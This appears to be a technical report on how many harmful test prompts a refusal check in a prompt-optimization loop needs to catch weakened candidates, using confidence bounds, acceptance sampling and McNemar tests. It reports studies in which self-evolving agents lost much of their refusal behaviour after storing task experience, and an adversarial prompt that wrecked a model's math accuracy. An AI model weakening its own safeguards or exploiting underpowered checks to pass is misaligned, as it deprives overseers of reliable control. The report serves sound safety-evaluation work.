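# Statistical power of refusal-rate checks in prompt optimization loops

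## How a prompt optimizer checks refusals

A large language model usually works from a prompt, text in which a developer describes the job and how to do it. The wording matters, sometimes a lot, and finding good wording by hand is slow. A prompt optimizer automates the search by rewriting the prompt many times (typically with another language model), running each version on sample tasks, and keeping the one that scores best.

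Developers also expect the model to refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware. A new prompt can change that behaviour, and the task score will not reflect the change if the sample tasks contain no such requests. Some optimization loops therefore add a refusal check, which runs each new version on harmful test prompts, often a few dozen, and rejects the version if the model complies too often. The protection this gives depends heavily on how many test prompts the check uses and how many versions go through it.

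### One round of the loop

In each round, the optimizer proposes a candidate, which is a rewritten prompt or agent instruction that could replace the current prompt. It scores the candidate on tasks and runs the refusal check. It then applies an acceptance gate, the rule for whether to replace the current prompt with the candidate or discard the candidate.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a well-documented example of the task-scoring part. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the full algorithm. The developer supplies examples and a metric that scores each output. GEPA sets some of the examples aside as a validation set and scores the starting prompt on all of them. To choose which prompt in its pool to improve, it finds the prompts with the top score on at least one validation example, drops any that another prompt dominates, and samples from the rest, favouring those that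 lead on more examples. The chosen prompt may therefore not have the best average score.

GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a minibatch of three training examples. A "reflection" model reads the transcripts and the feedback and writes a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same three examples. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the revised prompt to the candidate pool and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

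Three examples is a very small sample, but it only decides which candidates deserve a full evaluation. The validation sets are larger. Agrawal and colleagues used 45 problems for a mathematics competition (AIME), 111 for a privacy task called PUPA, and 300 each for two retrieval tasks and one instruction-following task. Their budgets with the model Qwen3 8B ran from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example together with its scoring. A candidate that survives the minibatch costs six rollouts plus a full validation pass, so these budgets leave room for somewhere between 11 and 35 fully scored candidates per task. (Proposals that fail on the minibatch cost only the six, so the number of prompts GEPA tries can be a good deal higher.)

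MIPROv2, an optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues used as a main comparison, works differently. According to the manual of DSPy, a programming framework that includes both optimizers, MIPROv2 first runs the program on training examples and saves the successful runs as demonstrations to put in the prompt. A language model then writes a batch of candidate instructions. In each trial of the search that follows, MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of past scores to pick a combination of instructions and demonstrations, then tests it on a minibatch of validation examples (35 by default). Every five trials, it takes the combination with the best running average and scores it on the full validation set. It returns the combination that scores best on the full set.

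The number of candidates varies with the settings. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) used 10 to 70 candidates per prompt for the original MIPRO, and on two tasks the budget was 50 full evaluations, or about 300 minibatch trials. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* lists GEPA presets of 6, 12 and 18 candidates, which come to roughly 1,330 to 2,045 scored runs for a program with two prompts and 100 examples.

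GEPA uses most of its model runs for validation, and Agrawal and colleagues propose smaller validation sets to reduce the number of runs. DSPy's GEPA code includes similar advice to use the smallest validation set that still matches the real task, and suggests trimming any set above 35 examples. *MIPROv2 Optimizer*, an older DSPy manual page now out of date, gave a maximum of 100 examples for a light run and 1,000 for a heavy one. Limiting validation sets is sensible for task scores, where a useful improvement is often several percentage points. Testing harmful prompts also requires model runs, so there is the same temptation to use fewer of them, but the changes in refusal rate that matter may be much smaller.

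### Where the refusal check goes

Neither GEPA's published algorithm nor the documented MIPROv2 procedure contains a refusal check. Both optimize whatever the developer's metric measures. A developer who cares about refusals has to include them in the metric or add a separate check.

A developer can easily include refusals in the metric. PUPA already combines two goals in one score, the quality of the response and the leakage of personal information. But when the score is an average, a gain on one goal can hide a loss on another. Suppose a developer mixes 50 harmful prompts with 300 ordinary tasks and weights them all equally. One extra harmful answer lowers the average by about 0.3 percentage points, and one extra solved task raises it by the same amount. A separate pass-or-reject step for refusals prevents gains on ordinary tasks from offsetting harmful answers.

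Reading a candidate prompt is no substitute for running it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for instructions that lower the score while leaving the task description intact. The resulting prompt included the statements that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this text before each question, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began ending its answers with a literal placeholder instead of a number. The attack deliberately targeted math scores and involved no refusals, but few people reading the prompt would have predicted such a large drop.

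### Two ways to be wrong

The failure rate of a prompt is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Its *true* failure rate is that share across all harmful requests of the kind the check is meant to represent. Because a check tests only a sample of these requests, it can pass a candidate prompt whose true failure rate is above the limit (a false pass) or reject one whose true failure rate is within the limit (a false rejection).

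Power is the probability that a test reaches a particular conclusion when that conclusion is true, so the term is ambiguous unless the conclusion is stated. A refusal check has one power to reject a bad candidate and a different power to clear a good one.

As a running example, suppose the current prompt fails on 1% of harmful requests, which the developer finds acceptable, and a worse candidate fails on 3%, which the developer does not. The optimizer tries 40 candidates, and the check uses 50 harmful requests. The developer adopts the strictest possible rule and rejects any candidate that fails even once.

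If the 50 prompts behave like independent draws, the 3% candidate refuses all of them, and so falsely passes, with probability 0.97^50, or about 22%. The check therefore has about 78% power to reject this candidate. A candidate as good as the current prompt passes with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the check wrongly rejects it about 40% of the time.

Allowing one failure in 50 doesn't rescue the check. False rejections of the 1% candidate fall to about 9%, but the 3% candidate now passes 56% of the time. Nor does a bigger test set help by itself, if the no-failures rule stays. Here is what that rule does at the sample sizes that GEPA and MIPROv2 use for task scores, with the running example for comparison:

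| Harmful prompts | Size taken from | 3% candidate passes | 1% candidate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | GEPA minibatch | 91% | 3% |
| 35 | MIPROv2 minibatch | 34% | 30% |
| 50 | Running example | 22% | 40% |
| 111 | GEPA validation set, PUPA | 3% | 67% |
| 300 | GEPA validation set, retrieval tasks | 0.01% | 95% |

With 300 test prompts and no failures allowed, the check rejects almost every candidate with a 3% failure rate, but it also rejects 19 out of 20 acceptable candidates. An optimizer using this check could hardly ever change anything. Reducing both errors at once takes more test prompts and a rule that tolerates some failures.

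These odds are each for a single candidate. The loop in the example has 40 chances to produce a false pass, and it then keeps the top scorer, whose measured score tends to exceed its true score (the winner's curse).

### A fixed limit, or no worse than before

The no-failures rule is an absolute check. It tests whether the candidate prompt's failure rate is below a limit, using only the candidate's results. A comparison check tests whether the candidate is no worse than the current prompt, so it needs results for both.

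Comparing a candidate with the current prompt seems natural because the optimizer is deciding whether to replace one with the other. But the comparison adds noise, since the current prompt's results also vary. In the simplest version, a candidate passes if it fails on no more of the 50 prompts than the current prompt does. If the two sets of results are independent, the 3% candidate passes about 38% of the time, compared with 22% under the no-failures rule. However, the check also rejects fewer candidates that are as good as the current prompt, about 27% instead of 40%.

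Comparison checks can also drift, because each accepted candidate becomes the prompt that the next one is compared against. If the check allows the failure rate to rise by half a percentage point each time, ten acceptances in a row can raise it from 1% to 6% without any single step breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this, but it doesn't help when the system starts far above any limit a developer would choose, as some agents do.

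### How large the drops are

This matters because optimizing a prompt for ordinary tasks may also change the model's refusals. The closest evidence comes from self-evolving agents, which store lessons from earlier tasks and put them into the model's context for later ones. (Loops that can edit an agent's code as well as its text might also delete a safeguard.) Neither of the experiments below used GEPA or MIPROv2, so they are evidence by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the model's weights stay fixed and only the text in its context changes. GEPA's reflection model is also instructed to write useful facts and general strategies into the new prompt, which resembles storing lessons.

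Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave the model requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without those strategies in its context. The refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them, so the failure rate, as this report defines it, rose from 0.6% to 45.6%.

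Even a check that used only five harmful prompts and allowed no failures would reject the evolved agent about 95% of the time. With 50 prompts, the chance of wrongly passing the agent is negligible.

The drops that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, measured are smaller and harder to see. They took seven models, let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only (web navigation in one setting, household chores in the other), and then gave them harmful tasks with the three most relevant pieces of experience in the context. Their measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks that ends in the unsafe outcome. With experience gathered in advance and then frozen, it rose for every model on all three benchmarks, 21 comparisons out of 21. The rises ranged from 1.8 to 14 percentage points:

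| Benchmark | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% to 23% | Qwen3-32B, 62% to 76%; Qwen3-235B, 39% to 53% |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | Qwen3-8B, 56.6% to 58.4% | GPT-4o, 56.9% to 63.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | Qwen3-235B, 25.3% to 28.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2, 24.5% to 36.4% |

The content of an agent's accumulated experience, rather than the length it adds to the prompt, seems to raise the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues tested this with agents that kept adding experience as they worked, by replacing the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% at the start, 51% with experience and 38% with the extra instructions. They suggest this happens because experience from ordinary tasks consists of examples of carrying out tasks and almost never of declining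 them.

Attack success and failure to refuse are separate measures, and either can rise more than the other. In the SE-Agent experiment, the rate of failure to refuse rose by 45 points but attack success rose by only 20, presumably because many of the requests that the agent no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code. Zhao and colleagues also found the reverse. Part of the measured loss of safety was a gain in competence, because the experience repaired the agent's output format and actions that used to fail now went through. Such repairs accounted for 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's flips from safe to unsafe on SafeAgentBench, but only 9% on BrowserART.

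Even if the figures are taken at face value as failure rates, a 50-prompt check would struggle to detect most of the increases. A rule that allows no failures is useless here because the lowest starting rate in the study is 15.6%, so it would reject these agents before they had learned anything. The alternative is to compare failures before and after. Under the simple rule above (pass if there are no more failures than before, with independent results), the check would miss the 14-point rise for Qwen3-32B a little under one time in ten and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 6-point rise on BrowserART about one time in four. It would miss Qwen3-8B's 1.8-point rise on Agent-SafetyBench nearly one time in two, and it would reject an unchanged agent almost as often as it rejected this one.

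## What a clean result on a small test set proves

A candidate that refuses all 50 harmful test prompts has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true failure rate may well be higher. Even the candidate with a 3% failure rate has a 22% chance of refusing all 50. A clean result does rule out high failure rates, and the cutoff can be calculated.

### The upper bound after zero failures

Let p be the candidate's true failure rate and n the number of test prompts. If the prompts behave like independent draws, the candidate refuses all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the probability reaches 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

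p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a candidate prompt has no failures on 50 test prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 test prompts without a failure.

The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, a bound calculated this way will fall below it in at most 5% of repeated tests. The probability that this particular candidate's failure rate is under 5.8% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad candidates are.

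When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the bound can be approximated as 3/n. For 50 prompts, this "rule of three" gives 6%. The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations without a complication, and gives it for samples larger than 30.

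*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a medical example that closely resembles a refusal check. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record is weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

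Winkler and his coauthors object to treating 1.8% as an estimate of the risk. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution for the risk before seeing the data) and updates it. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the data from the 167 patients give a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%. The answer depends heavily on the prior. Even among priors meant to be neutral, the 95% upper limit after 20 clean cases can be anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%.

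A developer could do the same with a prior centred on the current prompt's 1%, which would make a clean result on 50 prompts look much more reassuring. But that prior assumes a candidate usually behaves like the prompt it came from. The refusal check exists because it might not, as happened with SE-Agent, so the plain bound is safer for an acceptance gate.

### The bound after one or more failures

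The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to any number of failures. If the check finds k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. For k = 0 this is the formula above. For larger k, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics library can compute. Here are the one-sided 95% bounds for a few cases:

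| Harmful prompts | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 520 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A single failure is expensive. With one failure, the number of prompts needed for a bound below 1% rises from 299 to 473.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the method to a published result. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. So even with more than 300 prompts, the result is compatible with both the 1% and the 3% in the running example.

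Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. It takes the measured rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If there are no failures, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.)

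The formula isn't reliable just above zero either. With one failure in 50, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and the one-sided upper bound is 5.3%, which is lower than the exact bound for no failures. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

They don't recommend Clopper–Pearson as the replacement because its intervals are wider than necessary on average. They prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works much better in small samples. For 50 clean prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 5.1%. However, their main simulation draws the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, while a refusal check mostly deals with rates near zero, where the Wilson bound can be too optimistic. A candidate with a failure rate of 5.2%, just above the bound, passes all 50 prompts about 7%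 of the time rather than the intended 5%. An acceptance gate needs an error rate that holds for every candidate, so it seems worthwhile to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson bound of 5.8%.

With zero failures, the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a practical limitation of the method, since a model that rarely produces harmful outputs may produce none in the sample. A clean result is therefore not enough to tell such a model from one that never fails.

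### Choosing the test size and the allowed failures together

Factories have long faced the same problem with batches of parts. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests n parts from a large batch and accepts it if at most c are defective. A refusal check does this with harmful prompts instead of parts, and the no-failures rule is the case c = 0.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology explains the method in its engineering statistics handbook. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, the probability of acceptance is the binomial probability of c or fewer defects:

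P(pass) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

Plotting this against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, the "OC curve" of the title. The table lists points on the curves of seven plans. The plan with 52 tests is NIST's worked example and is almost the size of the check in the running example.

| Harmful prompts | Failures allowed | Pass at 1% | Pass at 2% | Pass at 3% | Pass at 5% |
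|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 21.8% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 91.1% | 73.6% | 55.5% | 27.9% |
| 52 | 3 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% | 73.9% |
| 150 | 2 | 80.9% | 42.1% | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 5 | 91.7% | 44.4% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| 521 | 9 | 96.1% | 40.5% | 4.9% | under 0.1% |

With around 50 prompts, changing the number of allowed failures reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. Allowing three failures almost eliminates false rejections of the 1% candidate, but the 3% candidate then passes 93% of the time.

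Adding prompts while still allowing no failures reduces false passes but increases false rejections. It takes 99 prompts for the candidate with a 3% failure rate to pass less than 5% of the time, and the check would then reject the candidate with a 1% failure rate 63% of the time.

Increasing the number of prompts and the number of allowed failures together, from 50 prompts with no failures to 150 with two, 300 with five and 521 with nine, makes both kinds of error less likely at each step. As the test set grows, the allowed failure rate settles a little below 2%, between the failure rates the check has to distinguish.

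To design a plan, a developer picks an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and the chance of error to tolerate at each. This gives two equations for n and c, which NIST notes have no simple direct solution, but a computer can quickly search for one. The smallest plan that passes the 1% candidate at least 95% of the time and the 3% candidate at most 5% of the time uses 521 prompts and allows up to nine failures. No plan that allows only eight failures can meet both targets, because keeping false passes under 5% requires at least 478 prompts, while keeping false rejections under 5% allows at most 471.

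This plan, which allows at most nine failures in 521, passes exactly the same candidates as a rule requiring the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound to be below 3%. Nine failures give a bound just under 3%, and ten give a bound above it.

The plan controls errors only at or beyond the two chosen rates. A candidate with a failure rate of 2% passes about 40% of the time, so a developer who would be unhappy with 2% needs to move the limit and run a larger test. Even with the present design, checking 40 candidates on 521 prompts each takes 20,840 model runs, almost three times the largest budget GEPA used with Qwen3 8B for an entire optimization.

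### How much a clean result should change the odds

A pass-or-reject rule treats all passes alike. Kaur instead asks how strongly a clean result favours a low failure rate over a high one, and measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at the high rate divided by its probability at the low rate. For a clean result on n prompts, the ratio is

[(1 − high rate) / (1 − low rate)]^n

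Multiplying the prior odds that the candidate is bad by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

A candidate with a 3% failure rate is 0.36 times as likely to pass all 50 prompts as one with a 1% rate. If half of an optimizer's candidates fail at 3% and half at 1%, about 26% of those that pass would still have the 3% rate, down from 50% before the check. A clean result therefore makes the higher rate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

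The likelihood ratio for a single failure in 50 is 1.10, so the 1% candidate is nearly as likely to produce that result as the 3% candidate. The no-failures rule therefore rejects candidates on a result that gives almost no information about which kind they are.

How small the ratio should be depends on how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur derives the threshold as 1 divided by the product of that number and the prior odds that the model is unsafe. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to reduce those odds to a hundredth. In the running example, that takes 226 clean prompts in a row, which a candidate with a true rate of 1% would produce only about one time in ten.

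Kaur's own calculations compare a harm rate with half that rate, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. These are the numbers of clean prompts required:

| Purpose | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
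| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts needed grows tenfold each time the harm rate falls tenfold, so with any limit on prompts, a clean result can't reach the chosen threshold if the harm rate is too low. Kaur approximates the lowest workable rate as −ln(threshold) divided by [maximum prompts × (1 − low rate/high rate)]. With a maximum of 100,000 prompts and the weakest threshold in the table, halving the odds, that rate is about 0.0014%, or one harmful output in 72,000. Kaur argues that below this rate, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

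The lowest failure rate that a clean result can help distinguish from half that rate depends on the number of test prompts, and a prompt optimizer runs very few per candidate. With 50 prompts, a clean result halves the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one only if the higher rate is above about 2.7%. It therefore does very little to help a developer tell whether a candidate fails on 1% of requests or 0.5%.

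Kaur also argues that above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the crossover is at 0.13%. The calculation is right but easy to misread. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so a single failure and a clean result both favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly, as Kaur acknowledges. For rarer harms, a single failure counts against the model more strongly than a clean result counts in its favour. When comparing 0.1% with 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54.

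A developer can also get more evidence per test by choosing tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In Kaur's made-up example, a campaign of adaptive attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt builds on the last. For a refusal check, harmful prompts that a weakened candidate fails much more often than a sound one are therefore more useful than prompts that nearly every candidate refuses.

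These calculations assume approximately independent trials. If many test prompts are variations on the same few requests, a clean result becomes more likely at any given failure rate, and the real bound for 50 prompts is looser than 5.8%. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The study found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, though, and the benchmark prompts may be more similar to real attacks.

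Kaur's power estimates for eight public evaluation suites concern a different task, detecting that one model's harm rate is half another's (0.5% instead of 1%). In 8,000 simulated comparisons per setting, with a 5% false-positive rate, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Both extremes are poor guides to refusal checks, because XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, so the differences in power reflect only the number of prompts.

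A clean run on AdvBench is good evidence that a model's true harm rate is below 1%, even though this comparison has low power. A model with a 1% rate would get through without a failure only 0.5% of the time. Detecting the difference between two models takes more prompts, and Kaur calculates that 80% power requires about 3,679 per model.

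## How many test prompts it takes to detect a drop

A standard formula for comparing two rates reproduces Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per model. It also gives the number of test prompts a refusal check needs to detect that a candidate fails more often than the current prompt.

### Separate prompts for each version

Suppose each version answers its own set of n harmful prompts. Call the current prompt's true failure rate p1, the candidate's p2, and their average p̄. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart and chest surgeons, give this approximation for the number needed per group:

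n = [z_α × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

The value of z_α depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm, which is concluding that an equally good candidate is worse. Hickey and colleagues use the value for a two-sided test, but a refusal check only needs to detect an increase in failures, so it can use a one-sided test. At a 5% false alarm rate, the one-sided z_α is 1.645. The value of z_β depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a candidate that is worse. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842.

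In the running example, p1 is 1%, p2 is 3% and p̄ is 2%. The two terms in the brackets are 0.326 and 0.166. Squaring their sum gives 0.242, and dividing that by 0.02² gives about 605 prompts per version, or 1,210 model runs for one comparison. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,830 prompts per version.

As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. The increase here is only threefold because a candidate with a 2% failure rate also gives less variable results than one with a 3% rate. For the same reason, a rise of a given size is harder to detect when the starting rate is higher (up to 50%):

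| Current failure rate | 1-point rise | 2-point rise | 5-point rise | 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,830 | 605 | 166 | 69 |
| 5% | 6,430 | 1,740 | 342 | 110 |
| 20% | 20,200 | 5,130 | 861 | 231 |
| 50% | 30,900 | 7,720 | 1,230 | 305 |

For the self-evolving agents that Zhao and colleagues tested, the formula gives about 134 prompts per version to detect Qwen3-32B's 14-point rise and 550 to detect Claude Sonnet 4.5's 6-point rise on BrowserART. Detecting Qwen3-8B's 1.8-point rise from a base of 56.6% would take about 9,300.

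The formula is less accurate when few failures are expected, but small checks also have low power under exact calculations. With 50 prompts per version and no failures by the current prompt, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) reaches 5% significance only if the candidate fails at least five times. A candidate with a 3% failure rate has less than a 2% chance of failing that often. The overall power is about 1%.

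### The same prompts for both versions

A developer can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same prompts. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and with separate test sets, one version might get more of the hard ones by chance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, state the gain as a formula:

variance of the difference = variance of version 1 + variance of version 2 − 2 × covariance

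If the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy.

Each test prompt now has a pair of outcomes. Only discordant pairs, in which one version refuses and the other does not, affect the difference in failure rates. Let b be the number of new failures, where the current prompt refuses and the candidate does not, and c the number of repaired failures, where the reverse happens. The measured rise in the failure rate is (b − c)/n.

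McNemar's test uses only b and c. If the two versions have the same true failure rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The exact one-sided p-value is therefore the probability of getting b or more heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Four new failures and no repaired ones give 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% significance level. Five new failures and no repaired ones give 3.1%. A significant rise therefore requires at least five discordant pairs, and if there are exactly five, all must be new failures.

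Suppose the candidate in the running example fails wherever the current prompt fails, and also on another 2% of requests. A test with 250 prompts would produce five new failures on average, but four or fewer about 44% of the time. An 80% chance of at least five requires 335 prompts.

Any repaired failures raise that number. The failure rate still rises by two points in each row below, but the changes in the opposite direction make the rise harder to see:

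| New failures | Repaired failures | Prompts needed (exact test, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of prompts | none | 335 |
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 3% | 1% | 670 |

In the last row, the candidate fixes every failure of the current prompt but fails on a different 3% of test prompts. Pairing then saves no test prompts compared with using separate test sets.

For a quick estimate, a developer can use the approximate formula in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a comparison of two screening tools for cancer patients in Nairobi. If D is the share of discordant pairs and d is the net difference, then

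n = [z_α × √D + z_β × √(D − d²)]² / d²

For the three rows, this gives 307, 462 and 616 prompts, about 8% fewer than the exact test requires. Without repaired failures, D equals d, so the required number of prompts no longer depends on the current prompt's failure rate. In that ideal case, detecting a rise from 20% to 22% also takes about 335 prompts, instead of 5,130 per version.

Agents with high failure rates may be far from that ideal, because their outcomes can flip in both directions even when nothing has changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports retests of Claude Opus 5 and a Gemini model. Their overall rates were similar to the first run's, but in one set of 18 items Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 11 and Gemini on 15. The task was engineering judgement, so the numbers may not carry over to refusals, but they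 are a reason to measure discordance before relying on pairing to save runs.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that the exact test's false alarm rate rarely came close to the 5% it allows, even with 100 pairs, which reduced its power. They recommend the less cautious mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With four new failures and no repaired ones, the p-value is then 3.1% instead of 6.25%, and the number of prompts needed falls from 335 to about 275.

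The mid-p test does not guarantee that the false alarm rate stays below 5%, although it did in all 9,595 scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues calculated. A false alarm here only means discarding an acceptable candidate, so the extra power seems worth having.

Researchers already use McNemar's test on refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) runs each request with and without a short prefix, such as a claim of legal authority, and counts only the requests where the prefix changes the outcome. Comparing two prompts in a refusal check is nearly the same, except that the check looks for fewer refusals and the study looks for more. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals when requests come with images, publishes both discordant counts for every comparison so that readers can recalculate the p-values. An optimizer's log could record the same two numbers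 for each candidate.

A test with 50 pairs of prompts can detect only large differences in refusal rate. In *Qistas*, a plan published before running any models, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) propose to test whether a model refuses one social group's harmless requests more often than another's. They assume that 15 of 50 pairs will be discordant. A two-sided exact test then has 80% power only if the discordant pairs split about 84% to 16%, which is a difference of roughly 20 percentage points in the refusal rate. Their protocol requires any report of "no evidence of an effect" to state the smallest effect the test could have detected, and the same rule would be useful for refusal checks.

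### A published comparison with too few prompts

Even published comparisons between models can rest on too few prompts. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues, which presented OpenAI's o1 as better than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts by measuring a published figure, then ran two-sided tests that treated the models' results as independent:

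| Test set | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests refused, automated grading | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human grading | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

So the public data didn't establish that o1 was better on both counts, and under human grading they didn't clearly establish that it was better on either. If the true rates are close to the measured ones, a test of this kind would need about 820 prompts per model to detect the XSTest difference with 80% power, and about 3,200 to detect the difference under human grading. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original paper's overall findings sound because it also used larger internal datasets.

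Their tests don't account for the fact that both models were given the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 answered ten more than Claude. If o1 answered everything that Claude answered, the models differed only on those ten prompts, and the exact two-sided McNemar p-value is 0.002. If the two models never refused the same prompt, o1 alone answered 28 prompts and Claude alone answered 18, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. The result is significant as long as o1 refused no more than five of the prompts that Claude answered, but the published totals don't show whether it did.

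The automated StrongREJECT result is less fragile, because the p-value would be only about 0.01 even if the two models had no failures in common.

### No significant drop, or a drop below a stated margin

After running a paired check, a developer needs a rule for passing the candidate. One option is to pass it unless the test finds a significant rise in failures. The null hypothesis is then that the candidate is no worse. A small or noisy test rarely finds a significant rise, so nearly every candidate passes. With 50 prompts and no repaired failures, this rule passes the 3% candidate 99.7% of the time.

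A non-inferiority test fails a candidate prompt by default, whereas an ordinary significance test passes it by default. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest rise in failures that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true rise is at least that large. The candidate passes only if the data rule this out, so a test with few prompts rejects nearly every candidate.

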